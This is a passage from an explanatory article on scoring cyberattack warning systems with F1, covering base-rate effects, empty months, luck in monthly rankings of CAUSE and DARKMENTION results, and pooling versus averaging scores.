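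F1 equals 2 × hits / (warnings + events). One more warning on a day when the probability of an event is p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, which means p must be more than half of it. To maximise F1, a system whose best F1 is 0.30 should therefore warn whenever the probability is above 0.15, although a warning at that threshold will be wrong 85 per cent of the time. The threshold should never be above 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1.

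Whether to warn on a given day therefore depends on the other days being scored. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 should get a warning if that is the highest probability in the batch. If there are many other cases and they all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67, the threshold is about 0.33, and the same case gets no warning. This is awkward for a live warning system, which has to issue or withhold a warning for the 3rd of the month before its forecasts for the 20th are available. The threshold also has little to do with what a missed attack or a false alarm costs the company.

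A system with no information gives every day the same event probability, the base rate b. Its best F1 is 2b / (1 + b), and the threshold for warning is half of that, b / (1 + b). This is less than b, so the system should warn every day. Direct calculation gives the same answer, because the expected F1 from c random warnings is 2cb / (events + c), which always rises with c. With four event days in thirty, one random warning gives an expected F1 of 0.05, ten give 0.19 and thirty give 0.24.

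Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they built a system to tag medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They chose the threshold for each term to maximize the average F1 across terms. For some rare terms, such as "Platypus", the model had almost no useful information, and the system assigned them to more than a third of the test articles. A team ranked by its average F1 across several attack types would have the same incentive to issue warnings constantly for the types it could not predict.

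A short record can instead lead a team to warn rarely. In the month with four event days, a single random warning has a 13 per cent chance of being a hit. If it is, F1 is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for warning every day. If a team tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest past score, it may keep one that scored well by luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and find F1 particularly prone to it.

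### Months with no events or no warnings

Precision is undefined in a month without warnings, and recall is undefined in a month without events. If a month has warnings or events but not both, F1 calculated from the counts is still zero. If it has neither, F1 is also undefined.

When F1 is undefined, *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0 by default and raises an alert. Users can have it return 1 instead, or a "not a number" value that the function leaves out of averages.

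The choice can decide which of two systems looks better over a year. In this invented year, five months have no events:

| Months | Events each month | System A: warnings, hits | A's F1 | System B: warnings, hits | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4, 2 | 0.50 | 6, 3 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | undefined | 1, 0 | 0 |

The mean of the monthly F1 scores depends on what the evaluator does with the undefined months:

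| Undefined months | System A | System B | A system that never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Count as 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Leave out | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |

System B scores higher if undefined months count as 0, and System A scores higher under the other two conventions. If undefined months count as 1, System B also scores lower than a system that never warns. Mean precision and mean recall change even more between conventions, because they are undefined in more months than F1 is. System A's mean recall is 0.25 if undefined months count as 0, 0.67 if they count as 1, and 0.43 if they are left out.

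Each convention also penalizes false alarms differently in a month with no events. If a month with no events and no warnings scores 0, a false alarm doesn't change the score. If it scores 1, the first false alarm lowers the score to 0 and any further ones have no effect. If it is left out of the average, a single false alarm brings it back in with a score of 0.

*Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case in a public competition run by the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search systems. The 41 entries watched Twitter for ten days and sent users posts on topics of interest. The score was the average value of the posts sent, not F1, but it had the same problem on "silent days", when nothing relevant to a topic appeared. The main version gave a system 1 for sending nothing on such a day and 0 for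 sending anything. A system that never sent a post would have scored 0.2339, ahead of 25 of the 41 entries. A second version gave every system 0 on silent days, and a system that never sent a post scored 0. The entry that came first on this version was 36th on the main one.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems*, compared the two versions on the previous year's entries and found "no discernible relationship" between them. They think both are defensible. Users want a system that sends nothing when there is nothing to send, but a user who receives nothing cannot tell whether that was the case. This second argument is weaker for attack warnings, because the company eventually gets a list of attacks and can see which months had none. An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting the number of false alarms in those months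 separately.

### A gap in F1 traced to the base rate

Hafsati and Loughzali (2026), in *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, give a well-documented example of a base rate producing an apparent difference in skill. They trained models to predict, from the audio of recorded meetings, when someone would make a backchannel, a short sound such as "mm-hm" that people make while listening. They scored the predictions much as evaluators score warnings, matching them one-to-one with backchannels that occurred within 0.3 seconds either side.

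The researchers tested the models on 14 meetings of people whose other meetings were in the training data, and on 24 meetings of people who were not in the training data. Average F1 was 0.073 for the familiar people and 0.044 for the new ones. To see whether chance differences between meetings could explain the gap, the researchers reassigned the labels "familiar" and "new" among the 38 meetings 20,000 times. Only about 3 per cent of the reassignments gave a gap as large, so the models seemed to work better for people in their training data.

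But the familiar people also made more backchannels, 1.48 a minute against 0.98. The researchers then set separate thresholds for the two groups so that both had the same number of false alarms per minute, and compared recall. At three false-alarm rates, recall was 0.016 to 0.040 higher for the familiar people, well within the variation between meetings. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the base rate, did not differ significantly between the groups either.

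Hafsati and Loughzali conclude that the gap in F1 is a base-rate effect, but the odds formula shows that the base rate accounts for only a little over half of it. Raising the new people's base rate by 50%, with detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, would lift their average F1 from 0.044 to about 0.060. The rest of the gap comes from different detection and false-alarm rates at the original thresholds. With only 38 meetings, the test could also have missed a small real advantage for familiar people.

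### Restating scores at a reference base rate

If the base rate is the problem, an evaluator can calculate what precision and F1 would have been at some agreed rate. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, estimate the detection and false-alarm rates from the test data and put them into the precision formula with whatever base rate is of interest. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, reach the same result by reweighting the false alarms. If b is the observed base rate and b₀ the reference rate, they multiply the number of false alarms by

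b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b))

and then calculate precision as usual. F1 combines this corrected precision with the ordinary recall.

For the example system at a base rate of 2 per cent and a reference rate of 10 per cent, the multiplier is 0.184. Multiplying the 49 false alarms by 0.184 gives 9, so precision becomes 12/21 = 0.57 and F1 becomes 0.59, the same as at a base rate of 10 per cent. Researchers in other fields use the same idea. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on language models, reports a calibrated F1 of this kind, and *Hybrid AI-enhanced lightning flash prediction in the medium-range forecast horizon* derives a formula for comparing the precision of lightning forecasts across data sets.

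An older method discards cases at random until the data have the desired base rate. Siblini and colleagues found that their formula gave nearly the same values as the average of 1,000 such samples of credit card transactions. A single sample is much less reliable. Brabec and colleagues tested an image classifier on a lizard species that appeared in one picture in a thousand, then discarded pictures without the lizard until it appeared in one in a hundred. The results varied considerably over 30 repetitions, although each sample had 5,000 pictures. They recommend keeping all the data and using the formula.

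The choice of reference rate can change which system has the higher F1. Compare the example system with a more aggressive one that detects 90 per cent of event days but warns on 20 per cent of quiet days. At a reference rate of 50 per cent, the aggressive system has an F1 of 0.86 and the example system 0.73. They tie at 20 per cent, and at 10 per cent the aggressive system scores 0.49 and the example system 0.59. *Mind your prevalence!* recommends 50 per cent as a common standard. Siblini and colleagues prefer a realistic figure, such as the historical average, because a rate of 50 per cent gives false alarms very little weight when events are rare. The realistic figure is better for warning systems, because they will not be used where attacks happen on half of all days. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting F1 against the base rate, which makes it harder for a team to pick the one rate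 that favours its system.

The correction reweights false alarms, which changes precision but does not change recall, so the ceiling on recall remains. If a system issues six warnings a month, its recall can be 1 when there are four events but no more than 0.6 when there are ten.

The correction also doesn't make a score less noisy. Brabec and colleagues prove an upper limit on the uncertainty of the corrected precision that holds at any base rate. They divide the half-width of the interval for the detection rate by the estimated rate, do the same for the false-alarm rate, and take the larger result. With a detection rate of 0.60 ± 0.06 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0010 ± 0.0001, the limit is 0.1. For Deb and colleagues' July baseline, whose recall of 0.50 has an exact interval of 0.07 to 0.93, the limit is at least 0.86, which barely constrains precision because precision always lies between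 0 and 1.

July had four events and August had ten. July's F1 can be restated at August's event rate by multiplying July's false alarms by a correction factor. When events are rare, this factor is close to the ratio of the two months' event counts, here 4/10, so July's three false alarms count as about 1.2. July's F1 then rises from 0.44 to 0.56, which accounts for more than a third of the difference between July's score and August's 0.75. But the corrected score would have been 0.77 if one of July's false alarms had been a hit, and 0.30 if one of its two hits had been a false alarm. The same two changes give uncorrected scores of 0.67 and 0.22, so the correction does not narrow the range.

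## How a weak baseline comes first in a monthly ranking

Research teams often rank systems by monthly F1 score, and a system places first whether it leads by 0.001 or by 0.3. When a month has only a few events, one lucky match can decide the order, so a baseline with little skill can finish ahead of a better system. In the CAUSE results, a simple baseline came first in many months, but that alone does not show that the baseline was weak or lucky.

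### Predicting attacks from the mood of hacker forums

Deb and colleagues tested whether the mood of hacker forums helps predict attacks. They collected 432,060 English-language posts from 113 forums, written between January 2016 and January 2018. Some forums were on the ordinary web and some on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

Three programs scored how positive or negative each post was. VADER looks up words in a dictionary that rates the intensity of each one, then adjusts for capitals, exclamation marks and negation. LIWC counts words in psychological categories, and the researchers used only the tone category. SentiStrength scores positive and negative feeling separately, and the researchers subtracted one from the other.

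The 113 forums and three programs gave 339 possible signals. The researchers averaged each signal by day, smoothed it over seven days, and checked how well it correlated with later attacks. They then fed signals into a model called ARIMAX, which predicts the daily number of attacks from the numbers on earlier days, its own past errors and one outside series, here the forum signal. They first trained the model on data from April 2016 to May 2017, then forecast and scored one month at a time.

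The sentiment signals competed with two rate-based models, *baseline* and *daywise-baserate*, which forecast mainly from past attack rates, and with three systems that used other outside data:

- *arimax*, which added counts of malicious activity from the tracking site abuse.ch
- *deep-exploit*, which used dark-web posts to predict which software flaws hackers would exploit
- *dark-mentions*, which applied rules to mentions of software flaws on forums and marketplaces

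Deb and colleagues describe daywise-baserate as a variant of arimax, so it may also have used the abuse.ch counts.

Each combination of two companies, three attack types and seven months (July 2017 to January 2018) had its own ranking, making 42 in total. A sentiment signal came first in 15 of them (36 per cent). The preprint's abstract says sentiment models can "outperform" leading deep-learning and time-series models. The journal version has the same results, but its abstract says sentiment models can "complement" time-series models.

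### A recount of the 42 rankings

Deb and colleagues do not say which systems came first in the other 27 rankings, but their six tables list the top five systems for each month. The recount below splits the rankings by number of events.

| Came first | All 42 rankings | Six events or fewer (13) | More than six events (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentiment signal | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| daywise-baserate | 17 | 7 | 10 |
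| baseline | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| arimax, deep-exploit or dark-mentions | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No system (all scored zero) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rate-based models came first in 23 rankings and the sentiment signals in 15. The rate-based models' share of first places was 62 per cent when there were six events or fewer and 52 per cent when there were more. The calendar explains this difference better than luck does, though we would also expect it if weak baselines won by luck when events were few.

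Sentiment signals came first in 11 of the 18 rankings from July to September, but in only 4 of the 24 from October to January. The loss of key forums late in the year may explain some of this decline. The later period also contains 9 of the 13 rankings with few events. In that period, the rate-based models led two thirds of the rankings with few events (6 of 9) and two thirds of the others (10 of 15).

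Some of the rankings also seem to have been made without the sentiment signals. Eight rankings list no sentiment signal, and seven of those eight have only four rows, though the tables have room for five. The rate-based models came first in seven of the eight. In the other 34 rankings, the rate-based models came first 16 times and the sentiment signals 15 times.

Many of the leads were small. For malicious email at Organisation B in August, the leading sentiment signal and the baseline both have a printed F1 of 0.54. The sentiment signal had 30 hits from 55 warnings, and the baseline had 34 hits from 70. There were 57 events, so their F1 scores to four decimal places were 0.5357 and 0.5354. A sentiment signal or a rate-based model led 38 rankings. In 12 of these, one more hit for a listed system from the other group would have put that group first.

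The tables show only the top five, so readers cannot use them to calculate a system's average score over the seven months. Seven of the rankings include neither rate-based model, and the models' scores there could have been just below the fifth-place score or close to zero.

### Months with one event

When a month has only one event, every system that catches it has an F1 of 2 / (warnings + 1), so the one that issued the fewest warnings comes first.

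Organisation A had one malicious-destination event in November. Daywise-baserate caught it with five warnings, for an F1 of 0.33. Two sentiment signals caught it with six warnings each and scored 0.29, and another caught it with 30 and scored 0.06. December also had one event, and daywise-baserate scored 0.18 with 10 warnings, just ahead of dark-mentions, which scored 0.17 with 11.

Catching an event with fewer warnings reasonably earns more credit, because a system that warns constantly will catch most events by chance. In the journal version of the paper, a warning must come before the event, so the window for malicious destinations covers 39 hours, half the length of a window that ran in both directions. If a system issues five warnings at random times in a thirty-day month, the chance that at least one falls within the 39 hours before a given event is 24 per cent. The chance rises to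 28 per cent with six warnings and 81 per cent with thirty. Catching November's event with five warnings was therefore better evidence of skill than catching it with thirty, but only slightly better than catching it with six.

The third ranking with one event was for endpoint malware at Organisation A in January. Dark-mentions caught the event with 15 warnings and came first with an F1 of 0.13. A sentiment signal with 37 warnings scored 0.05, and the baseline, with 64, scored 0.03. Arimax issued 19 warnings but missed the event, so it scored zero. If dark-mentions had missed it too, the sentiment signal would have come first despite 36 false alarms.

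### How often the worse system wins

A system with no skill can score well in a month with few events. Suppose a thirty-day month has four event days, the system issues warnings on five days picked at random, and a warning is a hit only if it falls on an event day. The system gets no hits 46 per cent of the time, one hit 42 per cent, and two or more 12 per cent. Two hits give an F1 of 0.44, the same as the baseline's score for malicious destinations in July. If ten such systems choose their days independently, the chance that at least one gets two or more hits is 72 per cent.

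CAUSE's matching rule made lucky hits more likely than this. With a 39-hour window before each event and no overlap between windows, a single random system gets at least two hits about 24 per cent of the time, and the best of ten random systems does so about 93 per cent of the time.

Luck can also reverse the order of two systems that both have some skill. Suppose one system catches 40 per cent of events in the long run and another catches 60 per cent, and both issue the same number of warnings, so the one with more hits has the higher F1. With four events, the weaker system wins when its hits plus the better system's misses total five or more. A hit by the weaker system and a miss by the better one each have a 40 per cent chance at every event, so how often this happens can be calculated from a binomial distribution with eight trials.

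| Events in the month | Weaker system wins | Tie | Better system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 4 | 17% | 23% | 59% |
| 10 | 13% | 12% | 76% |
| 40 | 3% | 2% | 96% |

Going from one event to four does not make it less likely that the weaker system wins, but it does make ties less common.

More competitors make a wrong winner more likely. The appendix of *STRABLE* (2026), a paper on comparing machine-learning models, points out that the best model fails to come first whenever at least one rival beats it. Adding up each rival's chance of beating it therefore gives an upper limit on the chance that it fails to come first. With five rivals that each catch 40 per cent of events, the limit in a four-event month is 87 per cent. If the rivals' hits are independent, the actual chance is 43 per cent. It is lower because when the better system catches few events, several rivals tend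 to beat it in the same month. In another 31 per cent of months the better system ties for first place with a weaker one, so it wins outright about a quarter of the time. With forty events, at least one of the five rivals beats it in roughly one month in ten.

Real systems built on the same attack history tend to catch the same events, so they tie more often, and the weaker one wins less often, than if they hit events independently. Clustered events have the opposite effect because they amount to fewer independent tests.

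Forecasting tournaments have the same problem even with far more questions. Contestants give probabilities and are scored on the squared difference between each probability and the outcome. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers questions where the true probability is one half. A forecaster whose probabilities are always wrong by 0.1 beats one who always says one half 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions and 2 per cent of the time over 400. MacKay won a university tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, the margin would have to be above 0.02 for the winner to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

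The best forecasters may hardly ever win a contest with hundreds of entrants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants differed more from one another, and a few happened to err toward what actually occurred. When Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, but by less than one might expect. The simulation assumes that contestants make independent errors, and Aldous concedes that people who read the same evidence would often make the same mistakes.

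Readers of a ranking see only the order of the systems and have to infer their skill from it. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) calculates the probability that the second-ranked method is truly at least as good as the first, given the test results. One can do the same for recall by assuming that all values are equally likely beforehand and that the two systems' hits are independent. If one system catches three of four events and another catches two, the probability that the second is at least as good is 26 per cent. If they catch 30 and 20 of 40 events, it is about 1 per cent.

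### Was the baseline really weaker?

These calculations show that a weak system can easily come first, but not that the rate-based models in CAUSE were weak. The argument that they won by luck runs as follows:

1. The baseline came first.
2. The baseline is less skilful than the systems it beat.
3. So the baseline came first by chance.

A less skilful system can come first by issuing a more suitable number of warnings. In October, Organisation B had nine malicious-destination events. One sentiment signal issued 114 warnings, caught three of the events and scored an F1 of 0.05. With that many warnings, it could not have scored more than 0.15 even if it had caught all nine. Daywise-baserate caught only two events but came first with 0.24, because it issued just eight warnings.

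The second premise is harder to assess. Each sentiment model has more information than the baseline because it uses a forum signal as well as the attack history. But it has to learn from past attacks how that signal relates to future ones. If there have been few attacks, it can mistake a few coincidences for a real relationship, and its forecasts will then be worse than they would have been without the forum signal. The model is also flexible, since Deb and colleagues say in the journal version that it could use the attack counts from up to 21 earlier days and up to seven past errors.

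Simple forecasts often do well in other fields. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) found that a simple benchmark did better than the best of several models for 31 per cent of the many life outcomes tested. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict. One of the organisers' benchmarks used a country's last twelve monthly totals as its range of forecasts, and one team independently entered a forecast based on the same idea.

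For cyberattacks, Goyal and colleagues, who worked on the same programme and months, found that attack history alone gave "decent prediction performance" except for malicious destinations, which had too few events for ARIMAX to learn from. *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (2020) gives another reason past rates may forecast poorly. Companies record only a small fraction of attempted attacks, and in email data from two organisations, attacks became harder to predict as defences filtered out more of them.

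The rate-based models also led 15 of the 29 rankings with more than six events, where luck has less influence. One of them, Daywise-baserate, came first for Organisation A's malicious emails in every month from October to January, and for Organisation B's malicious destinations in every month from September to January. A weak system would rarely be lucky that many times in a row, but Daywise-baserate had little competition in several of these months. In December and January, for example, the other systems listed for Organisation B's malicious destinations issued no warnings.

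A system can rank first in a busy month without being able to time its warnings. In January, Organisation A received 40 malicious emails, and 17 of daywise-baserate's 18 warnings were hits, a precision of 0.94. If the emails had arrived at random times, the 33-hour windows before them would have covered about 84 per cent of the month, so most warnings issued at random would also have been hits. One-to-one matching would have removed a few of those hits, and any clustering of the emails would have left more of the month uncovered.

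So the second premise remains unproven. It is most plausible for malicious destinations, where the attack history was shortest, but the sentiment models were trained on the same short history. For malware and email, the tables contain little evidence that the rate-based models were weaker.

### The best of many signals

Luck can put a baseline first, but it can also help the best of a long list of sentiment signals. At least 22 different signals appear in the printed rows, and nine of them share 15 first places. The most successful signal, forum 210 scored with LIWC, is listed first four times, while daywise-baserate is listed first 17 times. The journal version also reports that a sentiment signal nearly always beat dark-mentions and deep-exploit when there was one to compare. That comparison, too, is between the best of many signals and a single alternative.

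Searching has a large effect when events are few. The next table again covers the systems that pick five of thirty days at random in a month with four event days, scored with same-day matching.

| Random systems tried | Best has at least 2 hits | Best has at least 3 hits | Average F1 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 72% | 9% | 0.40 |
| 22 | 94% | 19% | 0.47 |
| 285 | over 99% | 93% | 0.66 |

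The last row uses 285 because Goyal and colleagues had that many signals available, including counts of words on Twitter, blogs and hacker forums. Real signals are not independent, so a search through 285 of them is less likely to produce a high score by chance than the table suggests. In September, for example, signals from four forums had identical results for malicious destinations at Organisation A. Perhaps all four models issued much the same warnings because they relied mainly on the attack history they shared.

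Searching for the best model can also mislead when there is plenty of data. *4Cast Lab* (2026) tried ten forecasting models on random walks, series in which each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable change. No model can beat a forecast that repeats the last value, but picking the model that did best on the test data produced a false success in 32 per cent of the data sets.

Before scoring any warnings, Deb and colleagues looked for correlations between forum signals and attacks. They tried lags of 0 to 30 days, so 339 signals and three attack types would give 31,527 correlations for Organisation B alone. The preprint lists 11 with p-values below 0.0001, which means an unrelated signal would correlate that strongly less than once in 10,000 tries. With 31,527 tries, about three such correlations should appear by chance. More should appear if the p-values ignore the smoothing, because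 each day's signal shares six days of posts with the next day's.

The strongest correlation, 0.85 between forum 159 and malicious email, has the p-value expected from only about 18 days of data. The 11 correlations come from seven pairings of a signal with an attack type, and only two of those pairings have a signal that ever appears in the top five for its attack type.

Choosing the highest score also exaggerates how good the winner is. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this winner's curse in public rankings of AI language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. In one ranking of 173 models on 500 programming tasks, two models tied for first with 79.2 per cent, and the researchers estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to that score. When they ranked the models again on 268 randomly drawn tasks, each of the two leaders came first only about 30 per cent of the time. In theory, the exaggeration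 among equally good models shrinks as the square root of the number of tasks grows, so it should be much larger with a handful of events.

Xu and colleagues checked their estimates by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. A month with four events has too few to split, but evaluators can choose a signal in one month and see how it does later. In July, sentiment signals came first in five of the six tables. Only one of the five, forum 210 scored with LIWC, came first in the same table again, for Organisation B's malicious emails in December. Two never returned to the top five. Some signals were steadier. Forum 111 scored with LIWC was in the top five for Organisation A's endpoint malware every month from July to November.

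Goyal and colleagues also chose their signals by F1. They ranked the signals by *lift*, the ratio of F1 with the signal to the baseline's F1. The best lifts were well above 15, mostly for malicious destinations at Organisation B. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, a lift of 15 requires a baseline F1 below 0.07, and the researchers acknowledge that a poor baseline makes a large lift easy to achieve.

They then compared the best signal with the baseline for each combination of two kinds of model, two companies and three attack types. The baseline still beat the best signal in 2 of the 12 comparisons, for endpoint malware and malicious email at Organisation B. Those were the two longest lists of events, with 245 and 818 over the seven months in Deb and colleagues' counts.

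The best signals also differed between the two companies. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that their method picks up each company's particular weaknesses, but chance would produce differences too. Some of the best signals are hard to explain. Flaws in Red Hat's Linux software helped predict malicious destinations at Organisation B, which surprised the researchers because both companies used Microsoft products. For malicious email at Organisation A, the best signal for one of the two models was the number of flaws reported in Fedora, another version of Linux.

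## Longer scoring windows, and pooling counts instead of averaging months

An evaluator with several months of results can average the monthly scores, or add up the hits, warnings and events across months and calculate a single *pooled score* from the totals. Both methods use more events than one month's score does, but their results can differ a good deal and can even rank systems in a different order.

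### Forecast period, matching window and aggregation window

Three lengths of time affect a score, and people may call any of them "the window". The *forecast period* is the time one round of forecasts covers. The *matching window* is the largest gap allowed between a warning and an event. The *aggregation window* is the time over which the evaluator counts hits, warnings and events for one score. In Goyal and colleagues' main results, the forecast period and the aggregation window were both a month, while the matching window was 21 to 39 hours.

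A longer matching window makes each warning more likely to match an event by chance. A longer aggregation window leaves that chance unchanged but includes more warnings and events, which makes the score less noisy. A longer forecast period usually makes the task harder, because the system has to forecast further ahead.

Shorter windows also separate more warnings from the events they match. Suppose warnings come up to 39 hours before their events, and 19.5 hours before on average. About 12 per cent of the warning-event pairs will then straddle a boundary between weeks, compared with fewer than 3 per cent for months. If the evaluator matches each week separately, every such pair becomes a false alarm in one week and a miss in the next. The evaluator can avoid these errors by matching the whole record before dividing it into weeks or months.

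### The mean of monthly F1 and pooled F1

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, examined the choice between averaging and pooling in cross-validation, where researchers split their data into parts called folds and score each one separately. A fold with few positive cases is much like a month with few events. They found that researchers combined the folds in three ways, usually without saying which:

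- average the F1 scores
- average precision and recall, then calculate F1 from the two averages
- add up the counts, then calculate F1 once

In one of their examples, a program looked for 15 documents of a certain class among 1,504. Its F1 scores on four folds were 1.00, 0.89, 0.38 and 0.50. The three methods gave 0.69, 0.73 and 0.58 for the same predictions.

To find out which method was most accurate, Forman and Scholz simulated a classifier with a known true F1, such as 0.80. They divided 1,000 cases into ten folds, drew hits and false alarms at random, and repeated this a million times. Pooled F1 was almost exactly right on average. When positive cases were rare, the mean of the folds' F1 scores was too low if they counted folds with no predicted positives as zero, and too high if they skipped those folds. With one positive per fold, the smallest case, the mean works out at about 0.75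 under the first rule and 0.90 under the second.

Averaging monthly F1 scores biases the result downward because losing a hit lowers F1 more than gaining one raises it. Suppose a system catches two of a month's four events and raises two false alarms, so its F1 is 4/8 = 0.50. With one hit fewer and the same false alarms, F1 falls to 2/7 = 0.29. With one hit more, it rises to 6/9 = 0.67. The mean of these lower and higher scores is 0.48, but pooling the counts from the two months gives an F1 of 0.50. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) reports a significant downward bias from averaging over folds in research on recognising brief facial expressions.

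This bias is a tendency over many repetitions, so in a single data set the mean can still be higher than the pooled score, as it was for the 15 documents. Differences in base rate can also raise an average. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) warns that one fold with a much higher share of positive cases can have much higher precision, making an averaged precision-recall curve look too good.

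Pooling gives the months unequal weights. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate a general rule that a pooled ratio is the average of the separate ratios, weighted by their denominators. The denominator of F1 is warnings plus events, so

pooled F1 = sum of [(warnings + events) × monthly F1] / sum of (warnings + events)

Busy months therefore count for more. So do months in which the system itself issued many warnings, which means that two systems scored on the same months can have different weights. In this invented example, each month has ten events:

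| System | Month 1: warnings, hits | F1 | Month 2: warnings, hits | F1 | Mean F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 0.67 | 40, 6 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| B | 20, 9 | 0.60 | 2, 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

System A has the higher F1 in both months, but System B has the higher pooled F1 because most of A's warnings came in its worse month and most of B's came in its better month.

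The choice between pooling and averaging depends on what the reader wants to know. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with folds of 10 and 90 cases, where F1 was 66.7 per cent on the small fold and 80.0 per cent on the large one. The mean is 73.3 per cent and the pooled score is 79.6 per cent. The pooled score describes performance on a randomly chosen case, so it better suits an analyst who has to deal with every warning. Someone who wants to know how a typical month will go has a reason to use the mean, which describes performance on a randomly chosen fold, but with four events a month it has the bias that Forman and Scholz found.

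Pooling also removes the need for a convention for empty months, unless the whole record is empty. In the invented year where the ranking of the two systems depended on the convention, pooled F1 is 0.44 for System A and 0.54 for System B.

### Pooling the DARKMENTION results

Almukaynizi and colleagues published enough monthly detail to show how much the scoring method matters. Their system, DARKMENTION, learned rules linking talk of particular software products on hacker sites to attacks a set number of days later. It kept a rule only if attacks were more likely than usual after such talk. They tested it on the defence firm Armstrong from July to September 2017, scoring it monthly, and on the financial firm Dexter for four weeks in July 2016, scoring it weekly. They report that DARKMENTION's F1 was on average about 45 per cent higher than the baseline's at Armstrong and 57 per cent higher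 at Dexter.

The figures for the random baseline are averages of 100 runs, which is why it has fractional numbers of warnings, such as 11.759 in July. Multiplying its average recall by the number of events gives its average number of hits, so an evaluator can pool the baseline as well. The results for malicious email at Armstrong are:

| Month (2017) | Events | DARKMENTION: warnings, hits | F1 | Baseline: warnings, hits | F1 | Difference |
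|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 24 | 32, 10 | 0.357 | 11.8, 4.9 | 0.271 | +32% |
| August | 11 | 3, 3 | 0.429 | 12.0, 3.5 | 0.299 | +43% |
| September | 13 | 18, 3 | 0.194 | 12.8, 3.2 | 0.247 | −21% |
| Pooled | 48 | 53, 16 | 0.317 | 36.5, 11.6 | 0.275 | +15% |

DARKMENTION's F1 was well above the baseline in August and well below it in September, but one different outcome would have reversed either result. If one of its three August warnings had been wrong, its F1 would have been 0.286, below the baseline. One more hit in September would have raised its F1 to 0.258, above the baseline. The pooled lead is more stable but small. With 14 hits instead of 16, pooled F1 would have been 0.277, level with the baseline.

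Pooling the three months narrows the Wilson interval for DARKMENTION's F1 to 0.21 to 0.44, compared with 0.18 to 0.72 for August alone. Both intervals include the baseline's score, and both would be wider if the emails came in campaigns.

The largest gain at Armstrong was 178 per cent, for malicious destinations in July. There were four events, and two of DARKMENTION's 12 warnings were hits, so its F1 was 0.250, against 0.090 for the baseline. One hit would have made the gain 39 per cent, and three would have made it 317 per cent. The baseline issued only 3.5 warnings on average, and about one in ten was right. If each of 12 warnings had the same chance of being right, two or more would be hits about a third of the time. The largest gain at Dexter was 195 per cent, for a week with one malware event, which DARKMENTION caught with one of two warnings.

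Such gains have a large effect on an average. There are at least three ways to summarise the nine results for Armstrong and the eight for Dexter:

| How the gain is calculated | Armstrong | Dexter |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the separate percentage gains | 66% | 65% |
| Mean F1 compared with the baseline's mean F1 | 45% | 57% |
| Pooled F1 compared with the baseline's pooled F1 | 27% | 31% |

The middle row matches the published figures. The average of separate gains is the least reliable of the three, because a very low baseline score in one month with few events can produce an enormous percentage gain. Pooling roughly halves the published gains, but DARKMENTION still scores above the baseline at both companies.

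The pooled counts also show that DARKMENTION's lead came from higher recall, which it got by issuing more than twice as many warnings as the random baseline. At Armstrong, it issued 174 warnings in three months and the baseline issued about 73. Its pooled precision was lower than the baseline's at both Armstrong (0.24 against 0.29) and Dexter (0.35 against 0.41).

Issuing more random warnings would also have raised F1 somewhat. The rules may still have been useful, because extra warnings are less likely to match an event that isn't already matched. In real use, analysts could also have discarded warnings that looked weak, whereas the test counted every warning the rules produced. A fairer baseline would have issued as many warnings as DARKMENTION did.

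### Weekly and monthly scoring

Goyal and colleagues expected weekly forecasts to do better than monthly ones, but their baseline models' weekly F1 was about the same as monthly F1 or lower. They used months for the rest of the paper.

The researchers give two partial explanations. Weeks with no events got an F1 of zero, and when they removed those weeks, the weekly scores rose to about the monthly level in most cases. They also suggest that weak performance in the rest of the month could outweigh one or two strong weeks.

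The first explanation can account for a very large difference. If events were independent, Armstrong's long-run rate of about 1.5 malicious destinations a month would leave roughly 70 per cent of weeks with none. If all those weeks score zero, mean weekly F1 can't exceed about 0.30, however good the warnings are. The firm's rates for malware and malicious email would leave 20 and 16 per cent of weeks empty.

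Removing the weeks with no events also removes every false alarm the system raised in them, so a system that warned constantly through those weeks would score no worse for it. Adding up the counts from all the weeks keeps those false alarms and avoids a string of zero scores.

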